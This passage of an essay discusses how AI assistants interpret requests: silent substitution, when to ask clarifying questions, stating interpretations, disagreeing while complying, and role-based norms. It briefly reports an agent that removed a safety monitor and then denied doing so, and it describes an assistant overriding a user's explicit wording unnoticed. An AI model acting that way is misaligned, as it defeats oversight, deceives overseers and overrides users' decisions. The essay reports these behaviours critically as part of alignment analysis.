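The assistant should therefore leave them in, even though it would have been right to correct them if she had said nothing.

Sumers and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that learning what people usually mean can make unusual requests harder to follow. Their third learner was a neural network trained on the earlier games. Teachers in those games rarely described features they disliked, and the network mishandled messages in which they did. It also improved more than the other learners when messages came from many teachers instead of one, which the researchers took as a sign that it might be vulnerable to individual teachers' styles. A larger model trained on far more text might easily handle messages about disliked features, but it will still receive requests of kinds that were rare in its training data.

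Developers' rules can encourage silent substitution too. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec, a model should typically ignore instructions that are "not applicable", including those it suspects are mistaken. That works when a user types "2206" for "2026". But if the model finds the reviewer's request about spelling odd enough to suspect a mistake, the same rule would lead it to ignore what she asked. The 2026 Spec advises checking with a user who might not endorse her own request, which is safer because she can confirm it.

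Silent substitution may be harder to notice than an open refusal. The reviewer can see a refusal at once, but she has to compare the two letters to discover that the assistant corrected the spelling. If she doesn't, she may give the result a thumbs-up, and training on her approval would then reward the substitution.

### Asking, telling and objecting

An assistant that may have misread an instruction can ask the user what she meant. It should ask when the harm a question is likely to prevent outweighs the trouble it causes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant has misread "clean up my desktop", and answering a question would take the user a minute. If the assistant plans to sort the files and she could undo this in ten minutes, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.05 × 10, or half a minute, so it should go ahead. If it plans to delete files that would take her 20 hours to replace,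 the expected loss is an hour, so it should ask. The assistant is equally sure what she means in both cases, but the possible harm is different. This fits OpenAI's 2025 advice that a model should consider which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user intends, and ask where appropriate.

On a task with 50 steps, asking the user a one-minute question at each step would take most of an hour, and by the end she might be approving steps without reading them. The assistant can save time by asking only about choices that would be hard to reverse, or by asking several questions at once. Sometimes it can avoid asking by giving her two versions, as OpenAI's guidance on ambiguous requests suggests.

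*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) explains why standard tests are a poor guide to how often an assistant asks clarifying questions. Many tests have a model judge fixed replies that someone else wrote. Suppose a test offers two replies to "clean up my desktop", one that sorts the files and one that deletes them. A model may prefer the sorting reply every time, but when it writes its own replies, it may ask needless questions half the time or merge people's drafts one time in ten. The test can't detect either habit because neither fixed reply shows it. Developers can measure these habits only by letting the model write its own replies.

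An assistant can state how it interpreted a request instead of asking. "I took this to mean sorting the files into folders, and I haven't deleted anything" takes a few seconds to read and lets the user correct a misunderstanding. This works well if she can easily reverse what the assistant did. The assistant should put the statement where she will see it, since she may overlook a footnote.

The statement also has to be true. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the week before the new Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. When an assistant can change files or send messages, users therefore need a log of its actions as well as its own account of them.

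An assistant that understands a request but disagrees with it can follow the request and say that it disagrees. If a reviewer asks for nine pages, the assistant can write them and mention that few readers get past page two, which might change her mind. If she asks again next month, the assistant needn't repeat the warning unless it has new figures.

This remedy works less well for false claims in a document that other people will read. Suppose she tells the assistant to write that sales doubled, when they rose by half. If it objects in the chat and then puts her claim in the report, her readers won't know about the objection. She is entitled to decide how long her report should be, but not how much sales rose. The assistant can show her the correct figure and offer to write "rose by half" instead.

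### Norms for an assistant's role

So far, the assistant has interpreted requests by estimating what the user means or wants. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose AI assistant should instead aim to meet the standards of its role. They point out that people's preferences change over time and conflict across contexts, and that people often construct them from their reasons and values when they have to choose. An AI that tries to match a user's preferences therefore has no fixed target, whereas the standards for its role can stay the same while those preferences change.

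Suppose the reviewer asks an assistant to tidy up a paragraph that contains a weak argument. If the assistant tries to predict which version she would like best, it may replace the argument with a stronger one. If it follows the norms for a copy editor, it will correct the grammar, point out the weakness and leave the argument alone. A human editor who rewrote the argument would have overstepped even if the reviewer liked the new version, because changing it was her decision. An assistant that follows these norms can avoid the overextended reading without knowing everything about her tastes.

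Shared norms also help the user predict what the assistant will do without knowing what it has inferred about her. But a general-purpose assistant can be asked to act as an editor, a tutor or a critic, and these roles call for different responses to the same paragraph, so it still has to work out which one she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in the norms should negotiate them, which would limit a developer's power to impose its own idea of a good assistant. Even so, a majority could agree on norms that suit a minority badly, and pooled ratings can have the same problem.

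No list of norms can settle every case. Razeghi draws on Buyl and colleagues' distinction between three situations. Sometimes all the relevant principles favour the same answer, as when the reviewer asks whether a figure is correct and the assistant can see that it isn't. Sometimes they conflict. If she asks whether the report is any good just before presenting it, honesty favours mentioning a confusing chart, while care for her may favour reassurance. Sometimes no principle decides the matter, as when she asks for a heading to stand out and the assistant could make it bold or enlarge it.

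Written examples can help only if they include difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec, several considerations already support the same answer, so a model can't learn from them what to do when those considerations conflict. For example, almost any principle would rule out deleting someone's files based on a guess. An assistant would learn more about weighing honesty against care from the case of the confusing chart.

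Razeghi compares an assistant that has to apply principles with a judge, whose discretion is acceptable partly because she gives reasons that others can review. He recommends that an AI system or its trainers keep a record of why one principle outweighed another. In the chart case, the record might show that the assistant mentioned the problem because it thought the reviewer had time to fix it. If the reviewer was already on her way to the stage, she could correct that assumption without disputing the principle.
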